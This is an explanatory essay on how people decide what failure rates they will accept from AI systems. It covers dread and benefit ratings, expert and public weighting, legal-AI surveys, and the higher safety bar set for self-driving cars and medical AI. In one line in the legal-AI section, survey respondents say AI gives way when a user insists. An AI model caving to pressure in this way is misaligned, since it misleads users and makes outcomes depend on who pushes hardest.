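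Much of the dispute concerns averaging. Most psychometric studies average each hazard's ratings over all participants before looking for correlations. This cancels out individual quirks and produces neat relationships between hazards, but it also discards disagreements between people. To test how much this matters, Slovic and colleagues reanalysed the ratings of their 95 lay participants separately for each hazard. The correlation between dread and perceived risk was 0.68 across hazards, but averaged only 0.19 across people judging the same hazard. Dread therefore accounted for about 46% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards, but only about 4% between people.

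Slovic and colleagues called this "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals and gave several reasons to expect low figures. Careless answers don't cancel out as they do in group averages, and people use rating scales differently. Also, if everyone dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do. They pointed to a study by Gardner and colleagues, who sought a wide range of opinion on nuclear power by surveying 367 people, including environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. In that study, many of the usual relationships also appeared between individuals.

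Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) ran a better test in Santiago, Chile. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* notes that studies without averaging had usually also compared people instead of hazards. When the researchers separated the two changes, each weakened the results by a similar amount. So Sjöberg is right that averaging inflates the fit, but part of the drop comes from comparing people instead of hazards. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) concludes that the factors explain individual participants better than researchers had thought.

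A regulator can use averages to judge whether the public will be more alarmed by autonomous weapons or by diagnostic software. The nine traits are less useful to a city council that wants to know why half its residents oppose robotaxis, because they explain differences between people poorly. Attitudes to AI also depend on individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology, according to the survey study *What governs attitudes towards AI*.

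The list of traits may also be incomplete. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, names "Tampering with Nature", which isn't among the nine scales, as an important factor in whether people accept a technology. When Hussain and colleagues added data on the words people associate with each risk, the share of variation they could predict rose from 82% to 91%. The traits seem to miss some of the emotion a word carries and how common the word is. If so, a product's name might affect how risky it seems, even if its failure rate stays the same.

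Dread and unfamiliarity don't always emerge as two separate factors. In the Basel data, one dimension accounted for most of the variation, and newness and lack of knowledge were at least as closely related to it as to the second. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together in all four cases, as did the two knowledge scales, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor in two of them.

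Control is the least settled of these traits. It was grouped with unknown risk in 1978, with dread in 2013, and sometimes with neither in the 2026 paper. The core of dread, a feared event that could kill many people, is much more stable. We can therefore predict fairly confidently that people will react strongly to AI systems that could cause mass death, but it is less clear how they will react to a system whose only alarming trait is that they can't control it, such as a program that sets their insurance premium.

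### From dread to a failure rate

None of the nine scales measures how often the harm happens. If a company halved the crash rate of its self-driving cars, passengers would still have no control, a bad crash would still be fatal, and the technology would be just as new. The cars' trait ratings could stay the same even though the cars had become twice as safe.

The "how many times safer" question comes closer to giving a failure rate, but the rate an answer implies depends on what the respondent thinks the present rate is. Suppose two people both want self-driving cars to be five times safer than they are now. One thinks the cars have a serious crash every million miles, and the other thinks every 10 million. The first would accept one crash per 5 million miles, while the second would accept only one per 50 million, a standard ten times stricter.

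Slovic and colleagues describe an attempt by Fischhoff and two colleagues to include dread in a formal measure of risk. The measure scores each technology on deaths, illness, dread and unknown risk, then combines the weighted scores. The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a diagnostic tool scores 60 for expected deaths and 20 for dread, and an autonomous weapon scores 20 and 80. If deaths get 80% of the weight and dread gets 20%, the diagnostic tool is riskier, by 52 to 32. If they count equally, the weapon is riskier, by 50 to 40. Slovic and colleagues call the choice of a definition of risk a political act and say scientists should not make it alone.

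Dread ratings can help a regulator predict which AI systems the public will see as most dangerous, and perhaps which it will want regulated most strictly, though the 2013 results make the second prediction doubtful. A regulator could reasonably expect people to demand a lower failure rate from an autonomous weapon than from a spam filter, but couldn't tell from the ratings whether it should be 10 or 10,000 times lower.

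## Perceived benefit

Perceived benefit can make people accept a failure rate in two ways. It can compensate for the risk, as when someone knows that a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong but uses it anyway because it saves an hour a day. It can also make the risk look smaller, as when someone assumes that a chatbot is rarely wrong because they like it. Psychologists explain this second effect by the *affect heuristic*, the mental shortcut of judging a thing's risks and benefits from one's overall feeling about it.

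Someone who keeps using a chatbot while assuming it is rarely wrong hasn't accepted its real error rate, and might stop after learning how often it is wrong.

### Telling compensation from liking

In surveys, people usually rate the technologies they consider riskier as less beneficial. They see vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes as the reverse. Yet actual risk and benefit should be somewhat positively correlated across technologies, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. People's willingness to accept risk in exchange for benefit doesn't explain the survey pattern, since a person can consistently think that nuclear power is both very useful and very dangerous.

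*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested the affect explanation by telling people about only a technology's risks or only its benefits. If benefit compensates for risk, good news about benefits may make people more willing to accept a technology, but it shouldn't change how risky they think it is. If, as the affect explanation holds, people judge a technology by how much they like it overall, the same news should also lower their risk ratings.

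In the experiment, 219 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, before and after reading a short passage about each. After a passage on nuclear power's good safety record, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and its average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't mention benefits. But the passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

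Finucane and colleagues also asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 hazards, with about half of the students under time pressure. Feelings come faster than analysis, so hurried people should rely on them more. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was -0.45 with time pressure and -0.33 without it. This is weak support for the idea, because the difference was only borderline significant and time pressure cut the average time per rating only from about 5.5 seconds to 4.4.

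The experiment with the passages has replicated better. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered the average risk rating by about 0.6 points, and reading about high risks lowered the average benefit rating by about 1 point. But reading about low benefits did not raise risk ratings. If the same holds for AI, an impressive product may look safer than it is, but a disappointing one won't necessarily look more dangerous.

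Neither study shows that feelings cause the effect. As Efendic and colleagues point out, people may take "risky" to mean "bad". Or they may subtract the benefits before answering. A lower risk rating would then mean "more worth it", not "fewer accidents", and the effect would be compensation after all.

Asking people to estimate the failure rate would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could tell two groups the same facts about a diagnostic program's accuracy, tell only one group about its benefits, and then ask everyone how many tumours in 100 it probably misses and whether they would let it read their own scans. If the group that heard about the benefits is more willing but gives the same estimate, people are accepting the same perceived risk in return for the benefits. If that group gives a lower estimate, hearing about the benefits has changed what people believe about the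 failure rate, though both effects could occur at once.

### Seventy-one things AI might do

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI in fields from healthcare to security. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany. The survey used 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as "AI carries out medical diagnoses". Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value, meaning how positive or negative the development would be.

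On a scale from -100% to +100%, people's average rating was +35% for risk, -5% for benefit and -20% for value. They generally rated riskier topics as less useful (correlation -0.52). AI that creates valuable art was an exception, rated among the least risky topics (-11%) and also among the least useful (-38%), so the ratings reflected more than a general liking or dislike.

Brauner and colleagues then used the average risk and benefit of each topic to predict its average value. In standardised units, which express each rating relative to its typical spread across topics, the result was roughly:

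value = 0.71 × benefit − 0.50 × risk

If perceived risk rises by one unit, value falls by 0.50, and perceived benefit has to rise by about 0.7 units (0.50 ÷ 0.71) to restore it. The journal version, *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (2025), gives slightly different coefficients, +0.67 for benefit and -0.49 for risk, but the required rise in benefit is still about 0.7 units.

Like dread ratings, these ratings measure attitudes rather than failure rates. Starr's cube law related benefit to deaths per hour, but a unit of perceived risk doesn't correspond to any particular number of crashes or missed tumours. Some of the statements, such as "AI is misused by criminals" and "AI improves our health", describe a harm or a benefit rather than a system that could fail.

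Risk and benefit together account for 96% of the variation in value between topics, but this overstates how much they explain, because asking whether something is "useful" is nearly the same as asking whether it is "positive". The two ratings had a correlation of 0.90. The fit also doesn't show that people weigh benefits against risks, since a similar formula would result if they based all three ratings largely on one overall feeling.

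Philipp Brauner said in an interview for Dolan (2025), *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, that highlighting tangible benefits may do more for acceptance than trying to reduce risks. He called this finding controversial. It is also uncertain, because the survey compared different topics and didn't test what happens when a developer changes its product or its message. If a company did win people over this way, just as many of them would be hurt as before, so the greater acceptance would be an improvement only if people had been underrating the benefits.

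### How experts weigh risk

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), the same researchers compared the public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The experts saw less risk (+19% versus the public's +35%) and more benefit (+15% versus -5%). Even so, their average rating for value was slightly negative (-4%).

The experts also gave risk less weight. For this finding, Brauner and colleagues compared people instead of topics, measuring how strongly seeing more risk in AI in general was linked to valuing it less.

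| | Weight of benefit | Weight of risk | Benefit needed to offset one unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | +0.70 | -0.36 | 0.5 units |
| Experts | +0.62 | -0.20 | 0.3 units |

The public's figure is 0.5 in the comparison across people and 0.7 in the comparison across topics. As with dread, the two comparisons can give different results.

The figure for experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.5, given the margin of error on the weight of risk. The researchers recruited the experts partly through their own contacts, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. The comparison has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

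If the difference is real, better information alone wouldn't make the two groups agree. Suppose both accept that a new feature adds one unit of risk and 0.4 units of benefit. By these weights, the feature makes the system slightly more attractive to the experts and slightly less attractive to the public. An all-expert committee could therefore approve a trade that most people would reject.

### Generative AI in a rent dispute

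A risk rating doesn't show what people are worried about. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked people to explain their views. In June 2025, they gave 488 Germans, selected to match the population by age, gender and education, a story about a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Both use generative AI for legal advice, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge.

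Respondents rated how much they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were just above the midpoint and almost identical, at 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation. The similarity is perhaps surprising, because the mediation software takes a judge's place.

The strongest predictor of acceptance was the belief that AI recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased. Each extra point of this belief on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.3 points more acceptance. Acceptance of AI advice was also somewhat higher among older people, more right-leaning people, and people with a medium rather than low level of education. For AI mediation, the only significant predictor besides this belief was a high level of education.

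Knowledge of AI, frequency of use and views of the German legal system made no detectable difference. The last result is surprising if people compare AI with the courts it would replace, because those who think the courts unfair have more to gain. A general liking for AI could explain why trust in it mattered more, though the study didn't test this. Together, all the predictors explained only 11% of the variation between respondents.

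In their own words, respondents most often mentioned AI errors as a risk. The main benefits they saw were saving time and money and getting help with documents and procedures. Their explanations covered several recurring issues:

- **Human judgment:** Some wanted a person to decide, because AI lacks empathy and may miss what is particular to a case. Others would accept AI if a lawyer checked its work.
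- **Neutrality:** Some thought AI would be harder to corrupt than a judge. Others thought it too easy to manipulate, since it often gives way when a user insists.
- **Access:** AI could help people who can't afford a lawyer, but it could also favour those who know how to use it.
- **Complexity:** Several people were happy to leave simple disputes to AI and relieve the courts, but not complicated ones.
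- **Trust:** Some would never rely on AI in a legal dispute, while others would use it as an aid but warned against trusting it blindly.

Many of these people weighed benefits against risks, but a single exchange rate between the two often couldn't describe how they did it. Some set conditions, such as a human check. One respondent thought AI would overlook the individual features of a case and wrote that "cost and time savings do not outweigh this disadvantage". Making the tool better at unusual cases might persuade someone like that far more than making it faster or cheaper, which may have very little effect.

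### When one group gains and another bears the failures

Benefits can easily compensate for failures when the same person experiences both, but in a rent dispute the person who benefits from AI may not be the one who bears its failures. If a landlord uses AI to prepare a case, the tenant has to respond to that case, and Kieslich and colleagues note that people may have no choice about dealing with AI in this way. They also warn that people who are better at using AI may get better results, which would widen existing inequalities.

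Suppose a letting agency uses a program to screen applicants. It saves the agency $50 per application but wrongly rejects one applicant in 100, who then has to spend an extra $2,000 to find a home. The average loss is $20 per application, so the program produces a net gain of $30 and passes a simple cost-benefit test. But the agency gets the full $50 while the applicants bear the loss.

If the agency cut its application fee by $25, the average applicant would come out $5 ahead, but a wrongly rejected applicant would still be $1,975 worse off. The agency could afford to pay each wrongly rejected applicant $2,000, which would cost only $20 per application, but it would have to know which rejections were mistakes. An appeals process would find some of them, but many applicants would never learn that their rejection was a mistake.

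The affect heuristic could make this worse. An agency that is pleased with the program may underestimate how common wrongful rejections are. The people who benefit most from a system would then be poor judges of its risks to others, yet they often assess those risks. Kieslich and colleagues point out that the EU leaves risk assessment largely to the companies themselves.

People would probably accept fewer failures if they thought only a company was benefiting, but the evidence is indirect. *Misalignments in AI Perception* cites research in which people generally trusted AI for personal lifestyle uses but were more sceptical when companies or governments used it. Brauner and colleagues also cite an analysis of Chinese social media posts about medical AI, in which distrust of the companies involved was one of the main reasons for negative views. But people may distrust a company because they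 expect it to hide failures or cut corners on safety, rather than because they object to its profits.

Neither German survey can settle the question. Brauner and colleagues asked how useful each development would be without specifying who would benefit, and in the rent dispute both sides used AI. A direct test would describe the same diagnostic program, with the same error rate and saving, to three groups of people. The first group would be told that the saving pays for shorter waiting times, the second that it goes to the hospital's general budget, and the third that it goes to the manufacturer's shareholders. If the third group were less willing to accept the program but gave the same estimate of its errors, that would suggest people object to who gets the saving. If they also thought the program made more errors, their dislike of who profits would have made the same failure rate look worse.

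## The higher standard people set for machines than for humans

A diagnostic program and a radiologist may miss the same share of tumours, yet many people would accept the radiologist's misses and not the program's. Psychologists use *algorithm aversion* to mean preferring a human to an algorithm that performs at least as well. This matters to regulators because some laws and proposals rely on a *human benchmark*, a safety standard based on how well people do the same task. A system can meet that standard and still fail more often than the public will accept. Estimates of how much better than people a machine must be to be accepted range from 5% better to perfect, partly because researchers ask the question in different ways.

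### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, estimated from a survey of 499 people in China that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Interviewers showed everyone statistics on road deaths and injuries, then asked some people only about human-driven cars and others only about self-driving ones, so no participant compared the two or named that figure. Liu and colleagues then repeated the method in South Korea.

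To get a ratio from these answers, the researchers first work out what share of people find each level of risk "easy to accept" or "fully accept" it. For deaths, the levels ran from 1 in 1,000 people a year down to 1 in 10 million. They then fit a straight line to the share who accept a risk against the logarithm of its frequency, so that every tenfold cut in risk adds the same number of percentage points. For road deaths in South Korea, the lines were:

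human-driven: share accepting = −0.121 × ln(risk) − 0.891

self-driving: share accepting = −0.096 × ln(risk) − 0.752

Finally, they choose a share, read off the risk that this share accepts on each line, and divide the human-driven figure by the self-driving one. For a share of one half, these are the Korean limits given earlier, 10 and 2.2 deaths per million, so the ratio is about 4.6. Other shares give other ratios:

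| Share who accept the risk of death | Ratio in South Korea | Ratio in China |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 8.7 | 6.4 |

The highest ratios are the least reliable. For 80% of the Chinese respondents to accept them, self-driving cars would have to kill about one person in 133 million a year, far below any risk the interviewers asked about. The ratios were mostly lower for less serious harm. For injuries, they averaged 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

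The method also turns a modest difference of opinion into a large multiple. At 10 deaths per million, about 50% of Koreans accept the risk from human drivers and 35% accept it from self-driving cars. Cutting the risk of self-driving cars tenfold raises acceptance by only about 22 percentage points, so closing the 15-point gap requires cutting the risk by a factor of 4.6. Liu and colleagues warn that people struggle with very small numbers. If respondents can barely tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million, the lines will be too flat and the ratio too high.

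As a check, Liu and colleagues described a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver to 120 young South Koreans. They rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.61 on a ten-point scale, almost the same as the 4.62 an earlier group had given a taxi with an average human driver. This result is consistent with self-driving taxis having to be four to five times as safe to be equally acceptable, but doesn't establish it. When the two taxis were equally safe, their ratings had differed by only about half a point, so a self-driving taxi three or ten times as safe might have matched the human driver about as well.

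### Stated limits and real roads

The death rates people say they would accept are much harder to believe than the ratio between them. In South Korea, the real death rate from human driving was about eight times the stated limit. In China, half the respondents would accept 2.1 deaths per million people, but the actual figure was 188, about 90 times as high. Taken literally, these answers would rule out human driving in both countries. Since people drive anyway, they may also come to tolerate self-driving cars that cause more deaths than their stated limits allow.

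Liu, Yang and Xu nevertheless use the stated limits to define a stricter criterion. They call a risk "broadly acceptable" if half the respondents would accept it, which for self-driving cars in China means a death rate hundreds of times lower than today's. For a "tolerable" risk, their criterion is the ratio of between four and five. The later paper says this scheme isn't meant for immediate use in regulation.

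The risk that people already live with is arguably a better starting point. The fitted lines imply that about 24% of Koreans accept human driving at its actual death rate of 85 per million. The same share would accept self-driving cars at about 31 deaths per million, which is 2.7 times as safe. The same calculation for China gives 2.4 times. These rough figures suggest that people would find self-driving cars about as acceptable as today's traffic if the cars were between two and three times as safe.

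### Trust and fear

Liu and colleagues also looked at why people accept less risk from a self-driving car. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding in either a self-driving taxi or one with a human driver, and described both as being as safe as the average for all human drivers. On ten-point scales, the students felt more fear and dread about the self-driving taxi (6.3, compared with 4.0 for the human-driven one), trusted it less (5.4, compared with 6.4) and found its risk less acceptable (4.7, compared with 5.4).

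The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups can be explained by a third factor. Lower trust accounted for 0.48 points of the 0.73-point gap in risk acceptance, while negative feelings had no detectable effect. A repeat with 273 Korean students found the same pattern, although trust explained a smaller share of the gap (0.22 of 0.56 points). This fits the 2013 American survey, in which dread explained little of how much risk people found acceptable.

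Fear mattered more for the Korean students' willingness to ride, which was about 1.5 points lower for the self-driving taxi. Negative feelings accounted for 1.19 points of that difference. A person can therefore consider a robotaxi's risk reasonable and still be too frightened to get in.

Low trust might only mean that the students didn't believe what the researchers told them. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that a self-driving car is 20 times as dangerous as its maker says. The expected risk is then 2.9 times the stated one (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20). This person could hold humans and machines to the same standard and still want the stated failure rate to be about a third of a human driver's. If such doubt is common, a long and independently checked safety record might narrow the gap. The researchers measured trust but didn't try to change it, so their studies can't confirm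 this.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

A second paper called *How safe is safe enough?*, by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021), reports three American studies with 4,566 participants in all. In one, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average driver a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

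The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, which would make the respondent about three times as safe as the average driver. People who overrate themselves this much would feel less safe in a car that is only twice as safe as average than when driving themselves, so they set a higher standard for any other driver, human or computer. Algorithm aversion is the remaining difference in how people judge a human taxi driver and a self-driving taxi with the same safety record.

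Shariff and colleagues found both effects. People who rated themselves as safer than a self-driving car with a given safety level had a tenth to a quarter of the odds of accepting it, compared with people who rated themselves lower. The preference for a human driver was weaker and statistically significant only for cars that avoided 75% or 90% of accidents.

The self-ratings are more plausible than they seem, because a few bad drivers can cause a large share of accidents. Suppose nine drivers cause one accident each and a tenth causes ten. If everyone drove like the nine, accidents would fall 47%, from 19 to 10, so nine drivers in ten could truthfully claim to be much safer than average. Shariff and colleagues also suspect that many people misread the question and gave their rank among drivers. When they asked another 896 people for that rank directly, the median respondent claimed to be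 safer than 76% of American drivers. At least half the respondents therefore placed themselves in the safest 24%, so many of them must have been wrong.

In the remaining study, the researchers tried to correct the self-ratings by telling about half of the 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves, with driving as one example. This lowered the average self-rating from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard that people set for a human driver, but any drop in the standard for a self-driving car was too small to detect. So overconfidence may not be what makes people so strict about self-driving cars. The two go together, but that may be because some people choose high values on every slider.

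On average, participants in that study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. They held the machine to a standard 11 percentile points higher, but most of their demand for better-than-average driving applied to human drivers too.

### A much lower bar in Britain

British surveys suggest that the public would accept far smaller improvements. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that the firm DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in December 2024 whether they would use an automated vehicle. The survey compared the vehicle with a "competent and careful human driver", in line with the benchmark in British law. Of those asked, 3.7% would use the vehicle if it was slightly less safe than that driver, 36.8% if it was equally safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer and about 75% if it was much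 safer.

TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports another result from the same research that is even further from a ratio of four to five. Support for widespread use of automated vehicles rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if it would reduce the number or severity of serious injuries and deaths by 5%. A road system with 5% fewer casualties is only about 1.05 times as safe.

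The British and American questions differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Supporting a policy is easier than getting into the car. Someone setting a minimum with a slider also gives up nothing by asking for more safety, whereas someone who rejects a definite 5% cut in deaths and injuries forgoes that reduction. The sliders may therefore measure what people would like, while the British question measures what they would accept.

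The standard people set for self-driving cars also depends on how safe they think human drivers are. When DG Cities asked how many people died or were seriously injured on British roads in 2023, 92% of respondents guessed too low. Their average guess was 11,402, while the official figure was 29,711. Someone who wants self-driving cars to be only as safe as they imagine human drivers to be is in effect asking for cars 2.6 times as safe as human drivers are. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on how risky people find autonomous systems and neglected how risky they find the human drivers around them. Underestimating road casualties probably explains little of the Chinese and Korean results, though, because those respondents had just read the real statistics.

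Discussion can change people's minds about how safe automated vehicles should be. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people attended workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The share who thought a "careful and competent" driver was a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. People accepted this benchmark only once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. Some rural drivers expected automated vehicles to "make no mistakes", though they conceded that this might be impossible in traffic shared with people. But one participant in Leicester said that human drivers get some leniency after an accident and that automated cars need the same chance.

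### Doctors, nurses and software

The most direct comparison in medicine comes from a small poll at a Copenhagen hospital, reported in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023). The radiology department had started using a program that looks for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. The program was wrong about the first patient, and the team was surprised by how sceptical they became. They asked staff at a morning conference what error rate they would accept on these X-rays from human readers, and then from an AI model. The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI, or about three AI errors for every five human errors.

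Earlier tests had found error rates of 13% for the program and 10–14% for human readers. The staff's limit for humans was within that range, but their limit for AI was about half the program's error rate, even though the program performed as well as the human readers.

The poll was informal, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers left out one person, who would have allowed humans a 30% error rate and AI 80%. Including that answer would narrow the gap by raising the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. Misreading an arthritic knee isn't life-threatening, and people may be stricter about errors that are, such as a missed heart attack.

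For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed a questionnaire in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. Of these, 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. In one scenario, the researchers described the results of a nurse who decides which patients with chest pain need a referral, then asked how many mistakes would be acceptable from an AI system.

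| | Nurse | AI limit set by physicians | AI limit set by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies, out of 100 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Unnecessary referrals, out of 100 patients who don't need one | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups were much stricter about missed emergencies than about false alarms. The physicians wanted misses to fall by more than two-thirds but unnecessary referrals by only about a quarter. The public wanted no misses. A system could achieve that by declaring everyone sick, but it would then be useless, as Rasmus Arvidsson says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. It is harder to miss nobody while also sending home half of the patients who are well.

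These answers don't prove that Swedes hold machines to a higher standard than people. Respondents learned how well the nurse performs but set limits only for AI. If they had also been asked how many emergencies a nurse may miss, many might have said five or none. The results do show that most respondents wouldn't be satisfied with AI that only matched current human performance. But Arvidsson and colleagues note that a system of modest accuracy could be worth having if it saved staff time or reached people who get no care now.

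In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI system for diagnostic support must match the error rate of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard that nearly all practising dermatologists would, by definition, fail to meet.

### At work and at home

People also expect more accuracy from AI tools at work than in their personal lives. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 online survey of English-speaking adults in four countries. Of the 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1% said it was extremely important that the AI tools they use for work are accurate, compared with 8.8% for tools in their personal lives. Including "very important" answers, the shares were 67.0% and 32.9%.

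Yet about 34% of people said they would be significantly affected if AI apps were unavailable in their personal life, compared with 15% at work. So their higher standard for work doesn't seem to come from a greater need for the tools there. Besanson and Todeschini point instead to the more serious consequences of errors at work, where people have to answer for the results.

This survey can't show what failure rate is acceptable, because respondents said how important accuracy is and decided for themselves what "accurate" means. It also had no questions about human colleagues. The figures on missing answers are puzzling. About 14% of the full sample of 300 skipped each of the two questions, so at least 71% should have answered both, but only 57% did.

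### Why machines get less leeway

Some people worry that a machine's errors are systematic. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI system for missing a cancer, because they considered it human to make mistakes. Two of them said that a flaw in an AI system could be catastrophic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage.

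This worry has a sound statistical basis. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of tumours and their errors are unrelated. If both read every scan, together they will miss only 1%. Running the same program twice still misses 10%, because it makes the same mistakes both times. A hospital that replaced both radiologists with the program would then miss ten times as many tumours, although the program is as accurate as either of them. In practice, radiologists tend to find the same tumours difficult, so the difference would be smaller. Lenskjold and colleagues add that most approved medical AI is "locked" and can't learn from its mistakes as a new colleague would.

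A second explanation is that nobody seems to be responsible when a machine fails. In a Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues (2021), the public cared more about physicians remaining ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment than about any other feature of medical AI. But a responsible physician can both catch the program's errors and take the blame for them, so this result doesn't show which of these roles matters to people.

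Lack of control may be why some people would rather drive themselves than ride in a self-driving car. It explains less well why people set a higher standard for self-driving taxis than for human taxi drivers. Liu and colleagues and Shariff and colleagues both found this gap, though passengers have little control over either. People may still prefer that a human is in control, even if it isn't them.

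The reason for using a machine can also raise the standard. The Swedish women questioned why anyone would introduce AI into screening if it still made errors. When a product's main purpose is safety, people may also see its failures as a betrayal. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments in which people awarded larger damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. In another, people chose a vaccine that fails 2% of the time over one that fails 1% of the time but has a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. In a group of 10,000, that choice would leave 100 more people unprotected to spare one from harm by the vaccine. If people judge cars the same way, advertising self-driving cars as lifesavers may make each crash harder to forgive.

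Machines sometimes fail at things that people find easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people judged a predictive model less accurate when its errors were on tasks described as easy. A program that reads difficult scans better than specialists but misses an obvious fracture may therefore seem less accurate than it is.

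### When people prefer the algorithm

Not every study finds a bias against machines. Besanson and Todeschini contrast two well-known results. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make even small errors abandoned it for human forecasters who did worse. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, especially on objective tasks, a tendency called *algorithm appreciation*. Both results can hold if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lose faith quickly after seeing a mistake. The Copenhagen team's reaction to its first misread knee looks like an example of this.

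Patients may also care less about who makes a decision when they have to weigh it against other things. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* used conjoint analysis, in which people rank options that differ in several features and researchers work out how much each feature counts. Whether a human or an AI system made the decision about further eye treatment mattered little compared with the error rate and whether the result was checked. It made almost no difference whether the checker was a human or an AI system. Some patients wrote that AI should not be used at all, but the overall rankings did not reflect this view. Asking separately about humans and machines may therefore exaggerate how much the difference matters when patients choose.

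For some people, though, no failure rate would be low enough. In a 2026 American poll reported in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 32% said they would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. They may doubt such a guarantee, or they may simply like having a driver. At the other extreme, in Shariff and colleagues' study that used ranks, 19 people would have ridden in a self-driving car that was among the least safe drivers in the country, while only one person would have accepted a human driver that bad.

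### After a ride in a robotaxi

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who had never ridden in a self-driving car, and Liu and colleagues called for surveys of people who had. Riders are more positive. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, 40% of people who had already taken a driverless ride expected to feel extremely or very comfortable on another, while only 5% of people who had never taken one expected to feel that way (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

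*Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 811 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, where robotaxis are common. Of the 376 who had been passengers, 82% trusted the cars to be safe. Among pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who had only shared the road with them, 43–45% did, far above the national figure of 13%. Malfunctions worried 45% of passengers and 63% of pedestrians and cyclists, but about 55% of every group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. In Wuhan, another city with many robotaxis, about 66% of respondents in *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) agreed that the cars were safe, and 60% had used one.

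Such comparisons probably overstate the effect of riding, because people who already trust robotaxis are more likely to try one. Before an earlier British trial, described by DG Cities, 68.3% of participants agreed that automated vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones, compared with 29.9% of people in a national survey. After the trial, 83.6% of participants agreed. That rise of 15 percentage points was less than half the initial 38-point gap between participants and the public.

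None of these surveys measured how many crashes riders would accept, so it is unknown whether experience lowers the ratio of four to five. Researchers could find out by asking the same people the Chinese and Korean questions before their first ride and again some months later.

Greater trust after riding isn't good evidence that people have accepted the cars' true failure rate, because serious crashes are too rare for passengers to learn much about that rate from their own trips. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles and a robotaxi is ten times as dangerous. Someone who takes 50 five-mile trips has a 99.75% chance of avoiding a serious crash in the robotaxi and a 99.975% chance with a human driver, so they would almost certainly notice no difference.

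## How publics and regulators react after a failure

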